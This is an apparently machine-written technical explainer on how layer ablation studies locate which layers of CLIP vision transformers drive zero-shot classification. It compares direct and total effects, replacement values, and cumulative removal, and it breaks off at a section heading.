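# Which Layers of a CLIP Vision Transformer Do the Work of Classification: What Layer-by-Layer Ablation Shows

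## How CLIP classifies an image, and what it means for a layer to matter

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It maps images and short texts into one vector space, so that a picture and a sentence describing it end up close together. People use it to search for images with words, outline objects in a scene, and sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The half of CLIP that processes images is often a vision transformer, a stack of a dozen or more blocks with the same design. To find out which parts of the stack produce the classification, researchers use ablation, which means removing the contribution of some layers and counting how many more images the model gets wrong. This count is easy to misread for readers who don't know how the model gets from an image to a class name.

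### From captions to classes

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the original models on 400 million pairs of images and captions, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. At each step the training procedure takes a batch of pairs and compares every image in it with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. For an image $I$ and a text $t$,

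$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

where $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders. The batches are large. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained open versions of CLIP with 86,000 to 88,000 pairs at a time, so each image's true caption competed with tens of thousands of wrong ones.

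CLIP is trained without a fixed list of classes, so the user supplies one afterwards. Each class name goes into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The predicted class is the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification. Cherti and colleagues, like many others, write several sentences per class and average their vectors, but they choose the class the same way.

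The usage example in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository compares an image of a diagram with three candidate texts, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The code multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and each text by 100, then converts the results into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The probabilities are 0.993 for the diagram, 0.004 for the dog and 0.003 for the cat, but the similarities behind them are close together. Values of 0.255, 0.200 and 0.197 would give these probabilities, as would any three numbers with the same gaps. In a second example, which uses the 100 class names of the CIFAR-100 dataset, "snake" gets 65% and the runner-up "turtle" 12%, which corresponds to a gap in similarity of less than 0.02.

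These small gaps matter for ablation because studies usually measure zero-shot accuracy, the share of images whose true class ranks first. An ablation can shrink a gap from 0.055 to 0.001 and the image still counts as correct, while a much smaller disturbance can change the predicted class of the snake image. Most of the studies use ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. The text vectors stay the same in these studies, so any loss of accuracy comes from the change to the image encoder.

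### Inside the vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which treats an image like a sentence. The model cuts the image into square patches, flattens each one, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The model then puts one more vector in front of them, the class token, which does not stand for any part of the image. Its starting value is learned in training, and its final state represents the whole image.

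All the tokens then pass through the blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and the two do different jobs:

- An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads (12 in the smaller models below, 16 in the larger). For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of their vectors after a learned linear map.
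- An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) applies the same small two-layer network to each token separately. Nothing passes from one token to another.

Neither layer overwrites its input. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, of which every token has its own. Write $Z^{l}$ for the matrix that holds the residual streams of all tokens, one column per token, as they enter block $l$. Then in a model with $L$ blocks

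$$\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l}+\mathrm{Attn}^{l}(Z^{l}),\qquad Z^{l+1}=\hat Z^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}),\qquad l=0,\dots,L-1.$$

The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before every layer and once more after the last block. The model then multiplies the class token's normalised column of $Z^{L}$ by a learned projection matrix $P$ to get $M_{\text{image}}(I)$, the vector that the zero-shot rule compares with the texts. The comparison does not use the final patch tokens.

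Each layer only adds to the class token, so the final class token is its starting vector plus the outputs of all $2L$ layers at that token's position. There are 24 such outputs in a 12-block model and 64 in a 32-block model. Much of the work on CLIP's layers starts from this sum.

This report numbers blocks from 0, so a 12-block model ends at block 11. Dosovitskiy and colleagues count from 1 in their equations, and their table uses "layers" to mean blocks. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, also count from 1 in their equations, but they count from 0 when naming individual attention heads, so the last four blocks of a 24-block model are 20 to 23. Comparing claims about "layer 8" across papers therefore requires checking how each paper counts.

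A model's name includes its size and patch width. In ViT-B/32, B stands for Base and 32 means that each patch is 32 by 32 pixels. L stands for Large and H for Huge. Smaller patches mean more tokens and more computation, but not more blocks. Cherti and colleagues measured the accuracies below on ImageNet, using models they trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image–text pairs. The patch counts are for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

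| Model | Blocks | Numbered | Patch tokens | Entries per token | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 0–11 | 49 | 768 | 66.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 0–11 | 196 | 768 | 70.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 0–23 | 256 | 1,024 | 75.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 0–31 | 256 | 1,280 | 78.0% |

The same model name can refer to different weights. OpenAI also released a B/32, a B/16 and an L/14, trained on its private data, and its L/14 reaches 75.5% on ImageNet. The architectures match, but a result for one set of weights may not hold for the other.

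The class token starts as the same vector for every image, so it carries no information about the picture when it enters block 0. Each MLP layer processes one token at a time, so it can only transform information already in that token. All image-specific information in the final class token must therefore come from the patch tokens through attention layers.

Patch tokens seem to develop class information without the class token. *DyTox* (2021) describes a later design, CaiT, that adds the class token only at the last or second-to-last block to improve classification. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested whether patch tokens need the class token in a B/32 trained on labelled images (not a CLIP model). When they applied the model's final classifier to each patch token in the last block, it ranked the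 correct class first for 60.73% of the tokens. Stopping patch tokens from attending to one another reduced this to 0.12%, while stopping them from attending to the class token left the original figure unchanged. So in that model, patch tokens develop class information by attending to one another, and the class token can then collect it.

### Three meanings of "which layers matter"

The question "which layers matter" has more than one answer because the model has both patch tokens and a class token. People use the phrase to mean at least three things.

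The final class token is a sum, so one can measure how much the classification depends on each term. A layer's direct effect is the effect of what it adds to this sum, with all later layers held as they were. A layer that only changes patch tokens has no direct effect.

To find which layers the prediction depends on, one can alter a layer, let every later layer recompute, and see how the prediction changes. This gives the layer's total effect. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) does roughly this with CLIP B/32 and B/16. It trains sparse substitutes for the MLP layers, swaps them in over a range of blocks, and reruns zero-shot classification. Substitutes for late MLP layers worked well, as did substitutes that acted only on the class token. Substitutes for early MLP layers at the patch tokens accumulated more error. Part of that error may arise because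 a range that starts early replaces more layers, but the result is also what one would expect if the output depends on early processing of the patches.

To find the layers at which the class can be decoded, one tries to predict it from intermediate states without changing the model. A linear probe does this with a new classifier trained on the state, while the logit lens uses the model's own final read-out. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* applies the logit lens to a vision transformer with an ImageNet classifier, using a picture of a cat. The read-out gave "dog" from the residual stream entering block 9, and first gave "cat" from the stream entering block 10.

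Vilas and colleagues warn that linear probes may pick up features that play no role in the model's own classification. *Lab Note* (2026), subtitled "Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used" (CLS means the class token), describes a direct test. At a chosen layer, the test shuffles the class tokens among the 128 images of a batch, so that nearly every image continues with another image's class token. If accuracy holds up, the model did not need whatever the class token contained at that depth, even if a probe could read the label from it. However, the CLIP model in that test made its prediction from an average over tokens instead of from the class token, so the result does not directly apply to zero-shot CLIP.

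The layers that write the answer into the output, the layers the answer depends on, and the layers where the class can first be read off can all differ. Suppose that in a hypothetical 12-block model, blocks 0 to 7 gradually turn the patch tokens covering a cat into vectors that encode "cat", the attention layer of block 8 copies this into the class token, and blocks 9 to 11 contribute nothing to the answer. Only the attention layer of block 8 writes the answer into the output, but the answer also depends on blocks 0 to 7, because without them there would be nothing to copy. A probe on the patch tokens would succeed by the end of block 7, perhaps well before, while a probe on the class token would fail until block 8.

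In the best-known result about CLIP's layers, Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct contribution to the output comes almost entirely from the last four attention layers, with the MLP layers and earlier attention layers adding very little. They replaced terms in the final sum with their averages over many images, while each later layer still received its normal input. This is a sound way to find which layers contribute directly to the final class token, but it cannot show where the contributed information came from. They list the effects of early layers on later ones among the things they did not study. For example, an MLP layer in block 5 that turns fur and whiskers into "cat" at the patch tokens would score close to zero on their measure, even if the last four attention layers had no useful information to pass to the class token without it.

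## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

The result about the last four attention layers depends on four choices by Gandelsman and colleagues. They removed direct effects, replaced them with averages, accumulated the removals from the start of the network, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Different choices on the same model would give a different curve, and sometimes a different ranking of the layers. The choices below are in roughly the order a researcher has to make them.

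### Direct effect or total effect

Both measurements start with an intact run, in which the researcher saves the output of every layer. To measure a direct effect, the researcher subtracts the layer's saved output from the final class token, adds the replacement and applies the read-out, without rerunning any layer. To measure a total effect, the researcher inserts the replacement while the model is running, so every later layer computes on the altered residual streams.

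McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the two with notation from causal inference. Let $Y(I)$ be the quantity of interest for image $I$, such as a class score. Let $Z$ be the output of the layer under study, $z'$ its replacement, and $M$ the outputs of all the other layers, which took the values $m(I)$ in the intact run. The operator $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means overwriting a value by hand. Then

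$$\mathrm{TE}=Y(I\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z'))-Y(I),\qquad \mathrm{DE}=Y(I\mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\,M=m(I)))-Y(I).$$

The term "indirect effect" has different meanings in different papers. McGrath and colleagues use it for the influence that passes through other layers, excluding the direct route. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, use it for the total effect, which they measure by overwriting a neuron and letting the rest of the network run on.

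Direct effects take little compute to measure. One pass per image gives all 64 terms of a 32-block model, and the direct effect of removing any combination of them can then be calculated without running the model again. Total effects need a new partial run for every layer or group of layers removed.

A small example has both kinds of effect in it. Take one image and three layers, A, B and C, in that order. Let the mean output of each layer be zero, so that zero-ablation and mean-ablation do the same thing. (A layer can have a mean of zero and still be informative, if the vectors it writes for different classes cancel out over the dataset.)

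- A is an early MLP layer that writes only to patch tokens.
- B is an attention layer that copies A's result to the class token. This adds 0.5 to the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the score of its closest rival.
- C is a later layer that reads the class token. It adds 0.1 to the margin when B's signal is present and 0.3 when the signal is missing.

| What the researcher removes | B adds | C adds | Margin |
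|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A's direct effect | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A, and later layers recompute | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only the path from A through B to the output | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B's direct effect | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, and later layers recompute | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Removing A's direct effect does not change the margin, because A contributes no term to the final class token. If the later layers recompute without A, B has nothing to copy and its 0.5 disappears. C then adds 0.3 instead of 0.1, so the margin is 0.3. Letting B recompute without A while holding C at its original 0.1 isolates the path from A through B, and the margin is then 0.1. Removing B's direct effect also gives a margin of 0.1, because C stays at 0.1. If C recomputes after B is removed, the margin is 0.3.

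C's response is an example of self-repair, in which later layers make up for part of what an ablation removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it as the change in the output minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. For B this is $-0.3-(-0.5)=0.2$, so C restores 0.2 of the 0.5 that B supplied.

The number alone doesn't show how C compensates for B's removal. C may contain a spare mechanism that switches on when B's signal is absent, or it may normally subtract 0.2 in response to B and stop once B is gone. McGrath and colleagues saw both patterns in a language model.

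The same formula is misleading for A. A's direct effect is zero and its total effect is −0.3, so the formula gives −0.3, which looks like damage spreading downstream. C compensates here exactly as it did for B, but you can see this only by comparing the total effect (−0.3) with the effect along the path through B (−0.5). The second-order effect that Gandelsman and colleagues measured for CLIP's neurons follows such paths, from an MLP layer through later attention layers to the output.

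Removing a path in this way is called path patching, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops it into a general formalism. Versions differ in which layers they freeze. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) lets the sender's change reach a chosen receiver while keeping the attention heads in between frozen. It then inserts the receiver's new output in a last run and recomputes everything after the receiver. With A as sender and B as receiver, this version would let C respond and give 0.3. Getting 0.1 requires freezing C as well.

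### The final layer normalisation

The final class token is an exact sum, but the model applies layer normalisation to it before the projection $P$. For a class token $x$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$ itself, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

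Subtracting $\mu(x)$ keeps the layers' contributions separate, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The division is a problem because the divisor depends on the image and on all the layers' outputs together, so removing one layer rescales every other layer's contribution.

The usual remedy is to take the divisor from the intact run on the same image and treat it as a fixed number $s$. If $x=\sum_j c_j$, with one $c_j$ for each layer and one for the starting vector, then

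$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_j P\left(\frac{\gamma}{s}\odot\big(c_j-\mu(c_j)\big)\right)+P\beta .$$

The terms add up exactly to the intact image vector, and given $s$, each term depends on a single layer. Gandelsman and colleagues instead absorb $\gamma/s$ into the projection matrix and split the remaining part, which contains $\mu(x)$ and $\beta$, equally among the terms. Their total is the same, but the individual terms differ.

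If the researcher lets the divisor change, it can produce self-repair by itself. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a class score (they work with a language model's score for the next word) as

$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the score is 10, the removed layer contributed 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by enough to make $S/S'=1.02$. The score then changes by $0.2-0.51=-0.31$, although the layer's contribution was 0.5. No later layer has reacted; the smaller divisor has merely enlarged what was left.

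One study tested how often replacing an attention head's output shrinks the normalisation's divisor. It used one head in the small language model Pythia-160M and the words where that head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank for 90.66% of these words when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, for 98.75% with its mean output, and for all of them with zero. The study recommends either avoiding zero-ablation or freezing the normalisation.

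In CLIP, a new divisor multiplies every class score by the same factor, apart from the constant offsets that come from $\beta$, so it can change the ranking of the classes only by changing the size of the scaled part relative to the offsets. Cosine similarity then divides by the length of the image vector, which doesn't change the ranking because the length is the same for all classes. The two divisions therefore have fairly little effect on zero-shot accuracy, but they can change the margins between class scores. A study that reports margins should state whether it held the divisor and the vector length fixed.

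The normalisations inside the blocks do not change direct effects, which use the layers' outputs from the intact run. In a total-effect experiment these normalisations are also recomputed, so a removal early in the network changes the scale at which later layers receive the token.

### Zero, the mean, or another image's value

We can write a layer's output at some token as $a(I)=\bar a+\delta(I)$, where $\bar a$ is the average over a set of images and $\delta(I)$ is the part that varies by image. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zero-ablation removes both parts, whereas mean-ablation removes only $\delta(I)$. Resample-ablation inserts the output from another image $I'$, which keeps $\bar a$ but replaces $\delta(I)$ with $\delta(I')$.

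The constant part can be large and carry no information about the image. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers were trained with that 100 present, so performance may collapse when the head is zeroed, even though its output never depended on the input. Mean-ablation keeps the 100. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean "slightly more principled" because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network.

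Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) show in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* that zero and mean ablation can give very different results in a vision model. They studied DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision transformers trained on images without labels. Some versions have register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. They overwrote the registers after every block and measured how accurately a linear classifier predicted the ImageNet class from the final class token. In the small DINOv3 model, replacing the registers with zeros cut accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1% with the dataset mean, and 62.0% with either random noise of matching mean and variance or registers shuffled between images.

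Replacing the registers with zeros also disturbed the rest of the network much more. The final patch tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with their normal values, compared with at least 0.998 under the other replacements. So the model needed register-like values in those positions, but they did not have to come from the same image.

The class token behaved differently in the same study. Replacing it with its mean reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes and the same accuracy as zeroing it gave. Mean-ablation can therefore detect a component whose content matters, and where it disagrees with zeroing, the component's constant part is probably the reason. These results may not carry over directly to CLIP studies, because Parodi and colleagues replaced whole tokens at every depth, whereas most layer studies replace what one layer adds.

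Zero-ablation is still useful because it needs no reference images and tests whether a layer could be deleted. *Thinking Sparks!* kept it partly because the mean-ablation variants it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

The mean also has a weakness, because an average over many images may be a vector that no single image produces. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two reasons why performance falls when one replaces an activation. One is deletion, the loss of information about the input. The other, which they call spoofing, occurs when the replacement adds information that is false or conflicts with what the other components carry. Only the drop caused by deletion measures the component's importance.

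Their remedy is to replace a component's output with the constant that hurts the model least. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average than the best constant, so any additional loss from such a replacement must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-block language model, with a task that requires choosing the right name to end a sentence. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero-ablation, 33.0% of that under mean-ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. On this task, even mean-ablation overstated the typical component's importance about threefold. The method's drawback is that it requires fitting a constant for every component by gradient descent.

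Resampling replaces a layer's output with one the layer actually produces on another image, rather than with an average. But it also spoofs. If the output of a late attention layer on a dog photograph is inserted while the model processes a cat photograph, this removes evidence for "cat" and adds evidence for "dog". Both changes reduce the margin, by an amount that depends on which photograph the researcher drew. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative inputs for each ablation and still found large differences between draws.

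Resampling works best when the second input differs from the first in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark, while using activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows which handle the language. The equivalent for images would be two photographs of the same scene with different animals in it, which are harder to obtain than pairs of sentences.

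How much does the replacement matter in a vision transformer's own layers? Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several on a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images, scoring 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They replaced randomly chosen entries of the attention heads' outputs. Besides zero and the mean they tried "peak" ablation, which uses the most common value of each entry, and resampling from images made of random pixels. These are the accuracies, with the spread over three random selections:

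| Replacement | Half of the entries replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 80.32% | 80.32% |
| Zero | 48.65% ± 2.54 | 0.50% ± 0.37 |
| Mean | 48.65% ± 5.38 | 0.17% ± 0.17 |
| Peak | 47.72% ± 3.58 | 0.20% ± 0.00 |
| Random-pixel input | 39.29% ± 1.84 | 0.37% ± 0.39 |

The three constants had indistinguishable effects, and which entries the experimenters happened to replace mattered more than the value they used. Pochinkov and colleagues note that most of these entries have a distribution centred on zero, so replacing them with the mean is nearly the same as replacing them with zero. The low figure for resampling comes from random pixels, which don't resemble photographs, so it is weak evidence about resampling values from real photographs.

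This agrees with the register experiment. The larger the constant part of an output, the more the choice between zero and the mean matters. That part is small for many attention outputs and evidently large for registers. It may well be large for CLIP's MLP layers too, since Gandelsman and colleagues' paper on neurons describes their direct effects as close to constant.

Replacing an output with zero can push the network into an unfamiliar state only if later layers recompute using the replacement. They don't when a researcher measures direct effects. Zero still removes a constant vector from every image's representation, which shifts the scores of particular classes up or down by the same amount for all images. That shift can lower accuracy, but it has nothing to do with telling images apart.

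Experience with language models suggests that the choice of replacement affects the sizes of ablation effects more than it affects which components have the largest ones. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual questions, and the first MLP layer came top with zero, mean and swapped values, though the size of the effects varied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, reran its main experiments with mean-ablation as a check. A similar check in a CLIP study would take little extra work and would help show whether the results depend on the replacement.

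### One layer at a time, or many together

Removing one layer at a time shows what the model loses when the others are intact, but it can miss layers that duplicate each other. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. If either of two components is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary.

Cumulative ablation removes duplicates together. From the start, one ablates block 0, then blocks 0 and 1, and so on. From the end, one ablates the last block, then the last two. The toy example gives these margins:

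| Layers removed | Direct effects only | Later layers recompute |
|---|---|---|
| From the start: A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |
| From the end: C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C and B | 0 | 0 |
| C, B and A | 0 | 0 |

When layers are removed from the start and later layers are recomputed, the curve is flat between A and B because B has nothing left to copy once A is gone. The flat curve doesn't show that B does nothing in the intact model. When layers are removed from the end, A seems to do nothing because B and C, which pass its contribution to the output, are already gone. Each step of a cumulative curve measures the effect of removing a layer after the earlier removals.

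The two columns agree when removal runs from the end, because no later layers remain whose output could change. This holds in general if both the attention and the MLP layers are removed, and the final normalisation and the replacements are the same in both cases. If the replacements are zeros, the procedure is the logit lens, because skipping everything from block $l$ onwards leaves the class token as it entered block $l$.

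When the model is recomputed after each removal, the disturbances accumulate. If accuracy collapses after the tenth removal, the layer just removed may be essential, or the remaining layers may be receiving inputs too different from those they were trained on. Direct-effect curves avoid this problem because removing terms, in any order, leaves the remaining terms unchanged.

A compromise is to remove a sliding window of adjacent layers. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored activations to a corrupted run, which is ablation in reverse. Restoring a window of MLP layers together gave sharper peaks than restoring the layers one at a time and summing their effects. Sharper peaks are easier to read, but each one reflects the effect of the whole window and cannot be assigned to its middle layer.

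### The measure and the reference images

Zero-shot accuracy is easy to interpret and to compare between papers, but it doesn't change when an ablation shrinks the correct class's margin and leaves that class ranked first. In the first toy table, the image counts as correct in every row, even where the margin has shrunk by five sixths.

The score margin reflects those losses. Because it is signed, it also shows which layers work against the right class. The layers' contributions stay additive only if the rival class is fixed in advance, since the closest rival may change after an ablation. Zhang and Nanda recommend the language-model version of this measure, the logit difference, over the probability of the right answer. In their tests, probability could miss components that hurt performance.

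A third option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution over classes before and after the ablation. It needs no labels, and it picks up shifts among the wrong classes. But it is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. If the toy image has only two classes and its margins go straight into a softmax, removing B's direct effect lowers the probability of the right class from 0.65 to 0.52, and the divergence is 0.03.

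The number of test images limits how small a drop in accuracy an ablation can reliably detect. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points at 75% accuracy on 50,000 images, but about 1.3 points at 80% accuracy on 1,000 images, so a small drop in a quick experiment may be noise.

Mean-ablation also requires choosing which images to average over. In the first CLIP study, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over the ImageNet validation set and then evaluated on the same images. In their 2024 study, they averaged over about 5,000 training images and evaluated on the validation set. Using separate images is cleaner, but the overlap in the first study probably did little harm, since each image contributes only one fifty-thousandth of its own replacement. Parodi and colleagues varied the number of reference images from 100 to 5,000, and accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

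When a layer's output is replaced with its mean over a set of images, the kind of image matters more than the number, because the mean keeps whatever the images have in common. A mean over a dataset of birds keeps the layer's general response to birds and removes only what separates one bird from another. A layer that recognises birds but not species would then appear to do nothing, while a mean over all of ImageNet would reveal its contribution.

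### Reading a published ablation curve

These questions settle most of what a curve can support:

- Did the later layers recompute? If the text is vague, the code helps: arithmetic on saved outputs gives direct effects, and hooks that overwrite values during the run give total effects.
- What replaced the output, and at which tokens? Ablating a layer at the class token alone spares everything it does to the patches.
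- Which images supplied the mean, and do they resemble the test images?
- Does each point remove one layer or many, and from which end?
- Which layers stayed in place? A curve for attention layers may leave every MLP layer intact.
- Does the study report margins as well as accuracy, and did it hold the final normalisation fixed?
- Is there a control? Parodi and colleagues also zeroed four random patch tokens, which cost the small models at most one point and showed that the damage was specific to registers.

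*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is one of several open tools for running ablation studies, and it was built for vision. The library loads more than 75 image and video transformers, including models from OpenCLIP, the collection that holds the LAION-trained CLIP models. It can save every intermediate activation, ablate components by intervening in the forward pass, and apply a logit lens. It also works with ACDC, an algorithm that automatically searches for the components a behaviour depends on.

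Prisma uses the naming conventions of TransformerLens, the corresponding library for language models, so it is fairly easy to move code between the two. NNsight can intervene in many kinds of network but has no features specific to vision. Readers who need only direct effects can use the decomposition code that Gandelsman and colleagues released. Parodi and colleagues needed only PyTorch's forward hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer produces its output and can overwrite that output.

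## Measuring what each layer writes directly to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues got the result about the last four attention layers by splitting each image vector in three CLIP models into one term per layer. Because these terms lie in the same space as the text vectors, the researchers could also describe in words what individual attention heads contribute.

### Writing the image vector as a sum

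Combining the two update equations for block $l$ gives

$$Z^{l+1}=Z^{l}+\mathrm{Attn}^{l}(Z^{l})+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}).$$

Here $Z^{l}$ is itself $Z^{l-1}$ plus the two outputs of block $l-1$, so we can keep substituting until we reach $Z^{0}$. Multiplying the class token's column, written $[\cdot]_{\text{cls}}$, by the projection matrix $P$ then gives

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P[Z^{0}]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}P[\mathrm{Attn}^{l}(Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}P[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}},$$

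with the final layer normalisation folded into $P$ as in the previous section. ViT-L/14 has 49 terms: 24 from attention layers, 24 from MLP layers, and one from the starting class token. The starting token is the same for every image, so mean-ablating it changes nothing.

Each term is a vector of 768 numbers in the space that images and texts share, so a researcher can take its dot product with the text vector for "a photo of a dog", just as zero-shot classification does with the whole sum.

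### Replacing the terms with their means

The models were the B/16, L/14 and H/14 versions from OpenCLIP, all trained on LAION-2B. The means and the accuracies both come from the ImageNet validation set, as noted earlier. For L/14 Gandelsman and colleagues report these figures:

| Terms replaced in ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.25% |
| All 24 MLP terms | 74.12% |
| What the class token passes to itself in the attention layers | 74.38% |
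| Both of the above | 73.87% |
| Everything except the 64 heads of blocks 20 to 23, with each head reduced to 60 text directions | 72.77% |

Replacing all the MLP terms lowers accuracy by 1.13 points, and by between 1 and 3.5 points in the other two models. Each attention layer computes the class token's update as a weighted sum over all 257 tokens, including the class token itself. Removing the class token's own contribution lowers accuracy by 0.87 points, so nearly all of what the attention layers add for classification comes directly from the patch tokens.

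For the attention layers, they ablated cumulatively from the start of the network. Accuracy barely changes as the attention terms of blocks 0 to 19 are replaced with constants, then falls steeply over the last four blocks. They plotted this curve without tabulating it, but the last row of the table gives a rough estimate of the loss over the flat part. That row ablates the MLP terms and the terms of 20 attention layers and simplifies the remaining heads, and its accuracy is only 1.35 points lower than with the MLP terms alone ablated.

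The curve shows that the last four attention terms are nearly sufficient for classification. The point where accuracy begins to collapse is more informative than the collapse itself. Once every attention term is a constant, only the MLP terms still vary between images, so accuracy would stay high only if those terms could classify images alone.

Ablating the last layers first tests whether the early terms can make up for the loss of the late ones. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) did this with a CLIP B/16 in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. Accuracy quickly fell to zero when they removed the direct contributions of the last few layers, even though all the earlier terms were still in place. The accuracy of vision transformers trained on ImageNet fell more gradually and reached zero only after the direct contributions of more than half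 their layers were removed. The concentration in the last few layers is therefore not common to all vision transformers.

### Splitting the attention terms into heads and tokens

An attention layer's output is a sum over heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. Leaving out the normalisation before the layer, the class token receives

$$[\mathrm{Attn}^{l}(Z^{l})]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l}.$$

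Here $z_i^{l}$ is token $i$ as it enters block $l$ (token 0 is the class token), $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's learned value-output matrix, which determines what the head copies from a token and in what form. In L/14, this splits the 24 attention terms into 98,688 vectors $c_{i,l,h}$, one for each combination of layer, head and token. Summing them over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing them over heads and layers gives each token's contribution.

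The formula also shows how far one can take the claim that the image representation is "primarily constructed by these late attention layers", as Gandelsman and colleagues put it. The vector $z_i^{l}$ that a head copies is a running sum too:

$$z_i^{l}=z_i^{0}+\sum_{k<l}\Big([\mathrm{Attn}^{k}(Z^{k})]_i+[\mathrm{MLP}^{k}(\hat Z^{k})]_i\Big).$$

For a head in block 20, this sum contains the outputs of 40 earlier layers at that token, and the attention weights also depend on those outputs. The ablation changes neither the outputs nor the weights, so the decomposition attributes everything in the vector a late head copies to that head. "Constructed" accurately describes the final assembly of the class token, but direct effects cannot show where the copied information came from.

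Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that token $i$ in this split is a token at the input of a given layer, not a square of the original image. After 20 blocks, a patch token also contains information from other patches.

Still, a token's position seems to be a useful guide to where in the image its information came from. Gandelsman and colleagues took the dot product of each token's total contribution with the text embedding of the image's class to make a heatmap of the evidence. They then thresholded the heatmaps to separate object from background in 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, which labelled 75.21% of pixels correctly, against 70.27% for the best earlier heatmap method they compared. *TraceCLIP* (2026) treats the same token-by-head terms as local features that can be matched directly against text.

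### How TextSpan describes a head

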